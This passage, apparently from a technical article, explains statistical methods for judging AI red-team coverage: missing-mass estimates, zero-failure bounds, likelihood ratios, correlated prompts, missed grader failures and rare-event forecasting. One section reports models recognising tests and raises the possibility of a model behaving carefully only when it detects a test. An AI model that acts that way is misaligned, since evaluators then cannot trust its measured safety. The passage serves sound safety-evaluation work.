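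The statistician I. J. Good published a very simple estimate of it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Let n be the number of tests and f₁ the number of combinations that occur exactly once, known as *singletons*. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is

$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

This estimate can be justified by shuffling the n tests and looking at the last one. Its combination was new at that point if no other test has the same combination, which is true of f₁ of the tests. Each test is equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last test's combination was new is f₁/n. The next test should have nearly the same chance of having a new combination.

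The algebra gives the same result. If a combination c has probability p_c, then n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p_c)ⁿ, and exactly one of them hits it with probability np_c(1 − p_c)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing over all combinations gives the averages

$$E[\text{missing mass}] = \sum_c p_c(1-p_c)^n, \qquad E\!\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right] = \sum_c p_c(1-p_c)^{n-1}$$

The only difference is one factor of 1 − p_c, which makes the estimate slightly too high on average, by less than 1/n.

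Structural zeros add nothing to either sum, because p_c is zero for them. The team therefore doesn't have to decide which empty cells are impossible, and a mistake in its exclusion list cannot change the estimate.

Suppose 5,000 tests include 900 singletons. The estimated missing mass is 900/5,000 = 18%. McAllester and Ortiz (2003), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error*, proved limits on how far the missing mass can stray from its average, whatever the probabilities of the combinations. Adding a standard limit on the fluctuations of f₁/n gives a margin of error that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

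$$\left(1+\sqrt{2}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}$$

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), 5,000 tests give a margin of about 7 percentage points, so the missing mass is between about 11% and 25%. The error is usually much smaller than this margin because the formula has to cover the worst case. *On the concentration of the missing mass* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) tightened the part of the formula due to McAllester and Ortiz. With the formula as given, a margin of one percentage point would take about 255,000 tests.

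### What the 18% leaves open

The estimate does not show how many combinations are missing. The 18% could consist of 1,800 combinations with a probability of 0.01% each, or 1.8 million with a probability of 0.00001% each, and both are consistent with 900 singletons. The number of combinations seen exactly twice would help distinguish the two cases, since the first should produce a couple of hundred and the second almost none.

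The estimate also depends on how the team defines its attributes. Adding an attribute can split repeated combinations into singletons, so the estimate either stays the same or rises. In the General Social Survey data, no two respondents gave the same set of answers, so the estimate is 100%. This is reasonable because the next respondent would almost certainly give a new set too, but it doesn't show whether the survey missed anything important.

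The missing mass is the share of requests with unseen combinations, not the rate at which the model fails on them. These requests would add 0.18 percentage points to the model's overall failure rate if it failed on 1% of them, and 18 points if it failed on all of them.

A team more interested in failures can apply the formula to kinds of failure instead. Suppose the 5,000 tests produced 40 failures, and 15 of these were the only one of their kind. The chance that the next test produces a new kind of failure is about 15/5,000, or 0.3%. This is easy to confuse with the chance that the next *failure* is of a new kind, which is about 15/40, or 37.5%.

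In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) also use singletons, to estimate a model's minimum error rate on certain facts. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training, because the singletons indicate how many such facts it had no real chance to learn.

### Blind-spot mass

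Two applications from 2026 show how easily the estimate can go wrong. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) estimates how much of a system's use falls in situations with too little data. It defines blind-spot mass as the total probability of all states (combinations of attributes) with fewer than τ records, where τ is a threshold the analyst chooses. When τ is one, this is the missing mass, which the paper estimates as f₁/n.

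For their results, however, they estimate each state's probability by its observed frequency, the number of records in that state divided by n. A state with no records gets a probability of zero and adds nothing to the total. With a threshold of one, this method would give a blind-spot mass of zero for any dataset, no matter how small.

At higher thresholds the error can be minor. Pal and colleagues report a blind-spot mass of about 95%, at a threshold of five, for 275 hospital admissions classified by main diagnosis, which amounts to counting 261 admissions whose diagnosis occurred fewer than five times. Good's method also covers states already seen. It estimates the total probability of all states seen exactly r times as (r + 1)fᵣ₊₁/n, where fᵣ₊₁ is the number of states seen r + 1 times. Summing this over every r below five gives the share of records in states with *at most* five records,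 instead of fewer than five. The other 14 admissions can include at most one diagnosis with exactly five, so the correction is at most about two percentage points.

Pal and colleagues found the same 95% in data from wearable motion sensors, and they take this as evidence that the problem is general. But the figure depends heavily on how finely they divided the data. The sensor dataset has 1,674 short recordings of 12 activities, or about 140 per activity, and reaches 95% only after they split each activity by small differences in sensor tilt and movement intensity. A red team could get almost any blind-spot mass by adding or removing attributes.

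### An upper bound that is often too low

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the Good–Turing estimate to prerelease software. It treats each beta tester's report as a random draw from the user population and each defect as a class. If s defects appear in exactly one of n reports, the paper gives s/n as an upper bound on the chance that a user will encounter a defect nobody has reported.

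They argue that s/n should err on the high side because it treats every singleton as if it came from an endless supply of rare, undiscovered defects, when some are ordinary defects that happened to appear once. The sums above also show that this is true on average, but a developer has only one sample, and the estimate from that sample can still be too low.

The paper includes a simulation with 20 equally common defects, which shows how much this matters:

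| Reports | Average s/n | Average true value | Samples where s/n was at least the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 89% |

With 25 reports, the "upper bound" was too low in 47% of samples. It held in 89% of samples in the last row, but mainly because the reports in about 89% of them had already covered all 20 defects. The true value was then zero, and no estimate could be below it. If even one defect was missing, the true value was at least 5%, and s/n could reach that only with five or more singletons. The average sample had fewer than one, so the bound failed in nearly every sample where a defect was still missing.

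Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge that the estimate is noisy and suggest adding a margin for sampling error. With 25 reports, the formula given earlier has a margin of about 101 percentage points, so the estimate would not rule out any value.

The simulation also assumes that every user meets a defect. In practice most users meet none, and n has to include them, just as it includes the 4,960 tests without a failure in the example above. Dividing by the number of defect reports alone would greatly exaggerate the risk.

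The estimate also describes the software only as it was during testing. If a crash at sign-in stops 30% of users, it appears in many reports, so it is not a singleton and adds nothing to s/n. Once the developer fixes it, those users can get past sign-in and may run into defects that no tester could have reached. Retraining a model after red teaming creates the same problem, because the singletons came from the model before retraining.

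### Red-team tests are not random requests

All these estimates assume the next request comes from the same source as the earlier ones. In the example with 900 singletons, 18% is the estimated chance that the *red team's* next test has a new combination. It applies to users' requests only if the tests were drawn at random from those requests.

Red-team prompts are almost never representative of real requests, because red teamers are trying to cause failures, which Weidinger and colleagues contrast with innocuous use. A red team may try hundreds of ways to disguise a request for a weapon and never ask for a list of the drawbacks of Paris. Its missing mass, the probability that its next prompt falls in an untried combination, could be close to zero even when a large share of real requests falls in such combinations. STAR, for example, had no prompts in the cluster for images and software, which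 held 13% of the conversations that users had flagged.

Reweighting the tests to match real use cannot provide evidence about combinations nobody tested, because they have no results to weight. It can only correct for combinations that were tested too rarely or too often. For example, if users ask about a topic three times as often as the red team did, an analyst can count each test on that topic three times.

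Software testers already use the singleton estimate to decide when to stop fuzzing, which means feeding a program enormous numbers of machine-generated inputs. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that the result describes the tool's inputs, not the behaviour of users. They also warn against using lists with a single entry per defect. Every defect on such a list counts as a singleton because it appears only once, so the estimate is 100% however thorough the testing was. A red team that removes duplicates from its records before counting would also get 100%.

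Repetition by individual testers causes the opposite error. Eriksson notes that butterflies of one species tend to appear together, so it is more plausible to treat days of trapping as independent than single butterflies. Similarly, suppose 50 red teamers each choose a different combination and repeat it 100 times. The 5,000 tests contain no singletons, so the estimated missing mass is zero, even though the next red teamer would very likely choose a new combination. If we count testers instead of tests, all 50 combinations are singletons and the estimate is 100%, which is much closer to the truth. Anthropic's 2022 dataset has some of this problem because it includes a few prolific workers.

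Red teamers who find a weakness will also usually try variations on it, so the probability of testing each combination changes from one test to the next. An automated search like Query-Category Iteration is designed to do this, so its records are a poor basis for estimating missing mass.

The random sampling that Rahn and colleagues used as a baseline is better suited to estimating the missing mass. They compare it to "simulating a deployment" because the category generator imitates requests that people sent to chatbots. A red team with access to real requests could spend part of its budget testing a random sample of them and use only that sample for the estimate. The rest of the budget could go to adversarial tests and searches, which are better at finding failures.

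Even a good random sample describes only the people using the system when the team drew the sample. Someone who wants harmful output can keep trying unusual combinations until one works, and it matters little to that person that such combinations are very rare in ordinary use.

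## What zero failures in a tested combination show

In the invented red-team table, direct questions about weapons produced no harmful output in 60 tests in English and 8 in Thai. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate still plausible in each language.

### The rule of three

Suppose every test in a cell fails independently with probability p. Then n tests all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. The *95% upper bound* is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

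$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented this *rule of three* to doctors in the 1983 paper "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in "Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred" (1995) to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication in a particular operation.

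| Tests, all clean | 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | – |
| 8 | 31% | 38% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |

Asudeh and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of 30 examples for covering a group in a dataset. A red team that borrowed this rule would count a cell as covered after 30 tests without a failure, although the model might still fail there nearly 10% of the time (the upper 95% confidence limit). A model with a 5% failure rate in a cell would pass all 30 tests 21% of the time. Even passing 520 tests, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests called AdvBench, would not rule out failure rates up to 0.57% at the same confidence level.

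The bound alone does not show that the true rate has a 95% chance of being lower, because that claim needs a prior, a judgement about which rates were plausible before the tests. If all rates from 0 to 100% were equally plausible, 30 clean tests would give a 95% chance that the rate is below 9.2%. Another standard prior, which favours rates near 0 and 100%, lowers that limit to about 6%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting advice, and recommend a prior based on existing knowledge. A red team might base its prior on the failure rates in similar cells.

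### A thousand cells at once

Suppose a team runs 30 tests in each of 1,000 cells. In 800 of them the model never fails, and in the other 200 it fails 10% of the time. The probability that one of those 200 cells shows no failures is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so the team should expect about eight of them to look the same as the 800 safe ones. The upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5% for every cell with no observed failures, which is below the true rate of 10% in those eight.

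If the team wants 95% confidence that all the bounds for its clean cells are right, it can divide the 5% chance of error among the 1,000 cells. Each bound then becomes 1 − 0.00005^(1/30), or 28%. About 100 tests per cell would bring the bound back to 9.5%.

The correction is unnecessary if all 1,000 cells are clean, because if any cell had a failure rate above 9.5%, all the cells would come out clean less than 5% of the time. The team can also pool its 30,000 clean tests, which limits the *average* failure rate across the cells to 0.01%. But each cell contributes only a thousandth of that average, so a single cell could still fail more than 9% of the time.

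A risk calculation that used 9.5% for every cell would give 9.5% for the whole table, about 950 times the pooled bound. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several rule-of-three bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the 5% level suggests.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI audited about 700,000 responses from real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds, allowed a 0.5% chance of error for each, and assumed that the audit would detect any kind that occurred at least ten times. Under these assumptions, no new kind occurs in more than 0.00286% of responses, or about 1 in 35,000. If the audit were certain to detect even a single occurrence, the limit would be about 0.0008%.

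### How much a clean result should change beliefs

An upper bound doesn't tell a decision-maker how much to change their mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this by comparing two hypotheses: that the model's failure rate is an elevated p, or that it is an acceptable rp, where r is less than 1. Most of Kaur's examples use r = 0.5, so the acceptable rate is half the elevated one. The *likelihood ratio* of a clean result is its probability under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the acceptable rate:

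$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n$$

Multiplying the earlier odds of the elevated rate by Λ₀ gives the new odds. With 520 clean tests, an elevated rate of 0.1% and a lower rate of 0.05%, Λ₀ is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the elevated one only from 50% to 44%.

To reduce the odds to a fraction τ of what they were, a team needs approximately

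$$n \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{p\,(1-r)}$$

clean tests. Kaur uses the exact version of this formula to work out which claims a clean result supports. The columns are elevated rates, and the entries are the numbers of independent tests needed:

| Claim | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure rate has a 95% upper bound | any | any | any | any |
| The odds of the elevated rate halve | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
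| A model with the elevated rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds fall to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds fall to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The row that begins with 299 is the rule of three in reverse, since 3 divided by 1% is 300. Kaur looked at eight test suites, the largest with 2,100 items. That many items is enough for every claim in the 1% column, but only for the top two in the 0.1% column. For rarer failures, it supports only the upper bound.

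How far the odds need to fall depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a release unnecessarily. If it is 100 times as bad and the odds start even, the odds have to fall to a hundredth. This takes 915 tests without a failure if the elevated rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

Some failure rates are too low for testing to be useful. If a team can run at most 100,000 independent tests, finding no failures can't halve the odds that the model has an elevated rate below about 1 in 72,000. For harms this rare, Kaur thinks the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is below the limit, because those rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured. Whether a harm is below the limit also depends on the judge, since a stricter judge that counts borderline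 answers as failures would record a higher rate, which might be high enough to test.

Clean results will look more reassuring than they are if readers forget which hypotheses the table compares. In the 1% column, "the odds fall to a tenth" means that a 0.5% failure rate has become ten times as likely relative to a 1% rate. For a serious harm, even 0.5% may be far too high.

### When a clean result outweighs a failure

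Kaur also finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. This table converts the results for 520 tests into odds, with a row added for 0.2%. "Lower" means the result favours half the elevated rate, and "higher" means it favours the elevated rate.

| Elevated rate | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 to 1, lower | 6.8 to 1, lower |
| 0.5% | 3.7 to 1, lower | 1.8 to 1, lower |
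| 0.2% | 1.7 to 1, lower | 1.2 to 1, higher |
| 0.1% | 1.3 to 1, lower | 1.5 to 1, higher |
| 0.01% | 1.03 to 1, lower | 1.9 to 1, higher |

Kaur's main example is a failure rate of 1%. A model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 tests, and one that fails 0.5% of the time should fail two or three times. One failure and no failures are both fewer than expected at either rate, so both results favour 0.5% over 1%.

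The two results support opposite conclusions only when the elevated rate is below about 0.27%. Between 0.27% and 0.13%, the clean result is the stronger evidence, and below 0.13%, the failure is stronger. When failures are very rare, a clean result hardly changes the odds, while one failure nearly doubles them. If someone can reproduce the failure, it also shows that the model can produce the output.

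### Campaigns and positive controls

An expert red teamer usually tries a prompt, reads the answer and adjusts the next attempt. Kaur counts such a campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the ones before it. If the expert's general approach cannot work on the model, all hundred will probably fail for the same reason. A second trial means starting again with a different person and no shared notes.

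A hundred independent tests with no failures put an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate. But one unsuccessful campaign only puts an upper bound of 95% on the chance that the next campaign succeeds, and five unsuccessful campaigns lower that bound to 45%.

A campaign can still be worth more than thousands of fixed prompts if it is good at telling unsafe models from acceptable ones. Let q₁ be the chance that it gets harmful output from an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of n unsuccessful campaigns is

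$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

With q₁ = 90% and q₀ = 10%, one unsuccessful campaign gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the acceptable model. If the elevated rate were 0.1%, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to match this. But a high success rate alone doesn't make an attack method informative. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, even five unsuccessful campaigns give odds of less than 8 to 1.

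To estimate q₁, a team needs a *positive control*, a model known to have the harmful ability. The team runs the same procedure on this model several times and counts how often it finds the harm. A procedure that usually misses the harm in the control would probably miss it in the new model too. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report this rate.

A few runs on the control are not enough to estimate q₁ precisely. If nine of ten succeed, the 95% lower bound on q₁ is only 61%. With that value and the same q₀ of 10%, one unsuccessful campaign gives odds of 2.3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Estimating q₀ is harder because the team would need a model it already knows is acceptable.

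### Related prompts and missed failures

Benchmark prompts are often variations on a few templates, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*. If the prompts come in groups of m, and two results from the same group have correlation ρ, then

$$\text{design effect} = 1+(m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Each test counts as an independent test when ρ is 0, and each group counts as a single test when ρ is 1, as with the 60 copies of one prompt described earlier. With 25 prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 0.57% to 1.9%.

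Kaur warns against putting n_eff into the formula for the upper bound, because the design effect describes how much an average varies, not the chance of seeing no failures. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate. With the same numbers, this model gives a bound of about 1.2%, which is lower than the bound from n_eff but still twice what independent prompts would give.

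Sampling several responses per prompt causes the same problem. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported four harmful results among 328 prompts, but testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. As Kaur points out, users receive individual responses, but readers can calculate a failure rate only per prompt.

Failures that a grader misses also weaken the bound. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), an automated grader missed 76 of the 146 cases that people had labelled harmful. Sixty-three of the misses involved an educational or explanatory framing.

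*Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the target failure rate for the judge's errors, using the same relation between true and recorded failure rates as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If a judge catches 48% of failures and never raises a false alarm, a target of 1% for the true rate becomes 0.48% for the recorded rate. A team would then need about 624 tests with no recorded failures, instead of 299.

Such an adjustment needs human labels for outputs that the judge passed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human labels only for outputs that a judge had flagged, because labelling the rest would have cost too much. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a more useful check. Reviewers who knew neither verdict reread 84 responses on which the automated judge and a human had disagreed. They confirmed 58 harmful responses that the judge had missed and 8 false alarms.

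The rule of three would have been badly misleading for the coffee-ordering agent that Zhang and colleagues studied. No flags in 100 conversations gives an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, yet people found 23 defects.

### Tests that differ from real use

The upper bound applies to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot requests and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. Those requests came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks.

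OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" are real requests that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 0.0% of those about non-violent wrongdoing, but in actual use it produced such content in 11.4 of every 100,000 responses, according to Williams and colleagues. For extremism, four successive models all failed 0.0% of the test prompts, while their rates in use ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000. Even if the prompts perfectly represented actual use, ruling out a rate of 11.4 per 100,000 would take about 26,000 tests without a failure.

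Williams and colleagues propose taking recent real conversations and replacing the old model's last response with one written by the new model. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the Challenging Prompts. Its rate estimates were usually within a factor of five, though it underestimated one new kind of misbehaviour by a factor of 21. It cannot find failures that the sampled conversations do not trigger. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million.

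Reusing real conversations also makes tests harder to recognise. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from a test or real use, it classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for the simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

In the traditional alignment tests, the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use, and an automated monitor more often judged that this affected the model's decisions. Being able to recognise a test doesn't prove that a model behaves better in one. But if a model is careful only when it detects signs of a test, more tests of the same kind will only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves under test. The positive control doesn't solve this, because the control model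 may not detect those signs in the same way.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

A yes-or-no count does not distinguish a prompt that could never work from one that works once in a thousand tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows the harmful behaviour. They use the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest values among many more prompts.

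Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Going from one in 100 to one in 1,000 divides the exponent by 1.5, from −6 to −4. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase in prompts divides it by 1.5 again. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then have an exponent of about −2.7, which is a probability of 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 should have an exponent of about −1.8, or 1.7%. If the team had sampled only one response to each of the 1,000 prompts, it would almost certainly have seen no failures.

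In practice, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p), \qquad \log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Here S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. The forecast for the worst of n prompts is the score at which the line gives a share of 1/n. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that studies events such as record floods, gives some support for the straight line, because the highest values from many distributions follow this pattern.

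The main experiment covered instructions for 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological topics. For each, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their untuned base versions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

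Most of these forecasts concern the probability that the model outputs one fixed harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling responses. A real answer could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 responses per prompt and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

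The forecasts assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source, which would not be true if attackers adapted to the model. They also depend on just ten scores, so a different random sample of prompts can change them considerably.

### Forecasting methods from 2026

Sampling enough responses to measure small elicitation probabilities takes a lot of compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed why measuring them matters. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B's single most predictable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer.

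Their cheaper method is *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, sample responses from that, and correct for the change:

$$\text{estimated risk} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version is 10,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a ten-thousandth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, but requires access to the model's weights.

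Angell and colleagues also had another model reword the requests without trying to make them more effective. For one question about demeaning someone because of their gender, the estimated risk for Qwen2.5-7B was zero, but one rewording produced harmful answers 14% of the time. Repeated samples from one prompt with no failures are therefore weak evidence about that prompt's cell. Angell and colleagues forecast the worst case among unseen prompts fairly accurately, but those prompts were mostly rewordings of requests that were also in the test set, so the experiment didn't try new topics.

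Other researchers are looking for more efficient ways to estimate rare failures. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model but regularly shift effort towards partial responses that seem likely to end in the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead searches for rare events among the model's internal activations.

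Better estimates for the tested prompts do not help if the dangerous prompts are of a different kind. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method of Jones and colleagues to real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. One possible reason is that the scores do not follow a straight line. Another is that the later prompts include a rare kind missing from the test. In a red-team table, that kind would be an untested cell.

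In a constructed example of the second problem, a model has to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks make up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contains none, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contains at least one. When the test contains none, a line fitted to its 44 scores describes only the ordinary attacks.

Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to fine-tune the model so that its highest risk scores fall close to the line. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks much less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the error by a factor of about three. But the training set has to include the rare prompts, and the researchers tested the models only on kinds of prompt they had trained on, so a team could not use this method to prepare for a combination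 it had never thought of.

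## Can data alone show that a combination is impossible?

The upper bound from a clean run is always above zero. After 100,000 clean tests, though, a red team may want to go further and say that the model cannot fail on this combination at all. The argument would be:

1. The team ran many tests of the combination.
2. None of them produced a harmful output.
3. If a harmful output were possible, at least one of the tests would have produced it.
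4. Therefore a harmful output is impossible.

The conclusion does follow from the premises, but the team could be wrong about any of them.

A red team may have tested less of the combination than it thinks. Kaur constructs a simple case in which all of a model's failures lie in a region that users' prompts almost always reach and testers' prompts almost never do. The tests find no failures, yet the model fails nearly every user. No number of clean tests can rule this out without some assumption that links the testers' prompts to the users'.

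The judge may also have missed a harmful output. A team that reads only the flagged responses knows that the judge flagged nothing, which is a weaker claim than premise 2.

Careful work can make both of these mistakes unlikely, but it does much less to justify the assumption that a possible failure would have appeared in testing. A failure is possible if its probability is above zero, even if that probability is one in a trillion. However many tests a team runs, some positive failure rate is low enough that the tests would probably find no failures.

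The argument would work if there were a gap between zero and the lowest possible nonzero failure rate. Suppose the team knew that the rate was either exactly zero or at least 1 in 1,000. A model with a nonzero rate would then pass all of 3,000 independent tests less than 5% of the time, and it would almost never pass all of 10,000. The argument therefore depends on whether data can ever show that such a gap exists.

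### Empty cells with an expected count in the thousands

The strongest statistical evidence that a combination is impossible is an empty cell where the rest of the table predicts a large count. Mohri and Roark (2006), in *Probabilistic Context-Free Grammar Induction Based on Structural Zeros*, looked for such cells in about 40,000 *Wall Street Journal* sentences from the Penn Treebank, which annotators had labelled with their grammatical structure. Many combinations of grammatical pieces never occur in these sentences, and Mohri and Roark wanted to know which were missing because the sample was too small and which were missing because English grammar forbids them.

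They searched for pairs of events that are each very common but never occur together. Let c_a be the number of times that event a occurs, and P(b) the probability of event b. If the two are independent, the chance that b is absent every time is (1 − P(b)) multiplied by itself c_a times. The likelihood-ratio statistic, which also measured the misfit in the hospital table, then becomes

$$G^2 = -2\,c_a \ln\bigl(1-P(b)\bigr)$$

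The highest-scoring combination was a prepositional phrase made of "that" and a noun phrase. The Treebank gives "that" the same label as prepositions like "in" and "of" when it introduces a clause, as in "she said that it rained". Prepositional phrases and this use of "that" are both very common, but the two never combine. With a score of 7,153.1, the chance of an empty cell under independence is about 1 in 10¹⁵⁵³.

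That number is extremely strong evidence against independence, but it doesn't show that the combination is impossible. Independence predicts up to about 3,577 occurrences, and the Treebank clearly doesn't contain that many. If the expected count were 3, the cell would still be empty 5% of the time. The data are therefore compatible with a combination that is possible but about a thousand times rarer than independence predicts.

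We can be confident that this combination is ungrammatical because we know what "that" does in a sentence, which is also Mohri and Roark's explanation. Another of their examples, a full noun phrase joined by "and" to a bare noun, is missing because the Treebank doesn't label phrases that way. It is a structural zero of the labelling scheme, and it might have appeared if different annotators had labelled the data.

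Mohri and Roark's *Structural Zeros versus Sampling Zeros* gives some simpler examples. "The" and "of" are both extremely common, so if "the of" never appears in a large collection of text, it is a candidate for a structural zero. It does appear in their own note, because they discuss it. They also suggest "brand new york", since "brand new" and "new york" are both frequent. But a newspaper in the English city of York could easily write about a brand new York restaurant.

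They also say it may be better to allow a few occurrences, because errors in the text can occasionally produce forbidden sequences. A combination could then count as a structural zero even if people had observed it.

Mohri and Roark use the word "candidate" and set no score at which a candidate becomes a structural zero. They rank the empty combinations, forbid the highest-ranked ones, and check whether a parser, a program that works out the structure of sentences, becomes more accurate. In the note, forbidding the top 100 raised accuracy from 63.5 to 70.2 out of 100, and forbidding the top 2,000 raised it to 71.6. These gains show that the exclusions are useful, but not that they are all correct, because wrongly forbidding a construction that occurs once in a million sentences barely lowers a parser's accuracy. A red team may be looking for exactly the kind of harmful output that occurs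 once in a million requests.

A red team could run the same kind of test on its failure table. Suppose the rest of the table predicts a 2% failure rate for some cell, and 1,000 tests there produce no failures. If the true rate were 2%, the chance of that result would be about 1 in 600 million, so something must be lowering the rate there, perhaps safety training on that topic. But a model with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass all 1,000 tests 90% of the time, so the data barely distinguish that rate from zero.

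### Two rules from microbe research

Biologists who study gut microbes have more reason to believe that a gap is real. *MSPminer* (Plaza Oñate, Le Chatelier and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that works out which genes belong to the same species of microbe. Its input is a table of how many DNA fragments from each stool sample match each gene. Every strain of a species carries the core genes, but only some strains carry the accessory genes.

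Two genes from the same microbe should have counts in a fairly constant ratio. If one gene usually has 0.75 times the count of another, a sample with eight fragments of the second should have about six of the first. The program MSPminer classifies a zero as structural only if the other gene's count implies an expected count of at least six. If the gene were present, a Poisson count with a mean of six would be zero only about 0.2% of the time. The program labels all other zeros "undetermined".

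This rule is sensible because of the biology, and the number six has little to do with it. A microbe either has the gene or doesn't, and if it does, the gene's fragments should turn up in proportion to those of its other genes. The detected gene also shows that the microbe was in the sample and that the sequencing worked. Biology already separates the two cases, so the counts only have to show which one applies to a sample.

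The rule is less reliable when the expected count is close to zero. Several strains of one species can live in the same person. If only a tenth of the microbes carry the gene, an expected count of six falls to 0.6, and the count will be zero 55% of the time. Even without this problem, a 0.2% error rate produces many errors across 9.9 million genes and 1,267 samples.

Nobody knows of a similar ratio for language models. A model that fails on 5% of role-plays about fraud might fail on 2% of role-plays about weapons, or on 0.002%, and the rate could be too low to detect without being zero.

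Another rule from the same field needs much less evidence. Lin and Peddada (2020), in *Analysis of compositions of microbiomes with bias correction*, present ANCOM-BC, a method for finding species that are more abundant in one group of samples than in another. Before the comparison, it removes species that seem to be structurally absent from a group. If p̂ is the share of the group's n samples that contain the species, the species counts as structurally absent when p̂ = 0 or when

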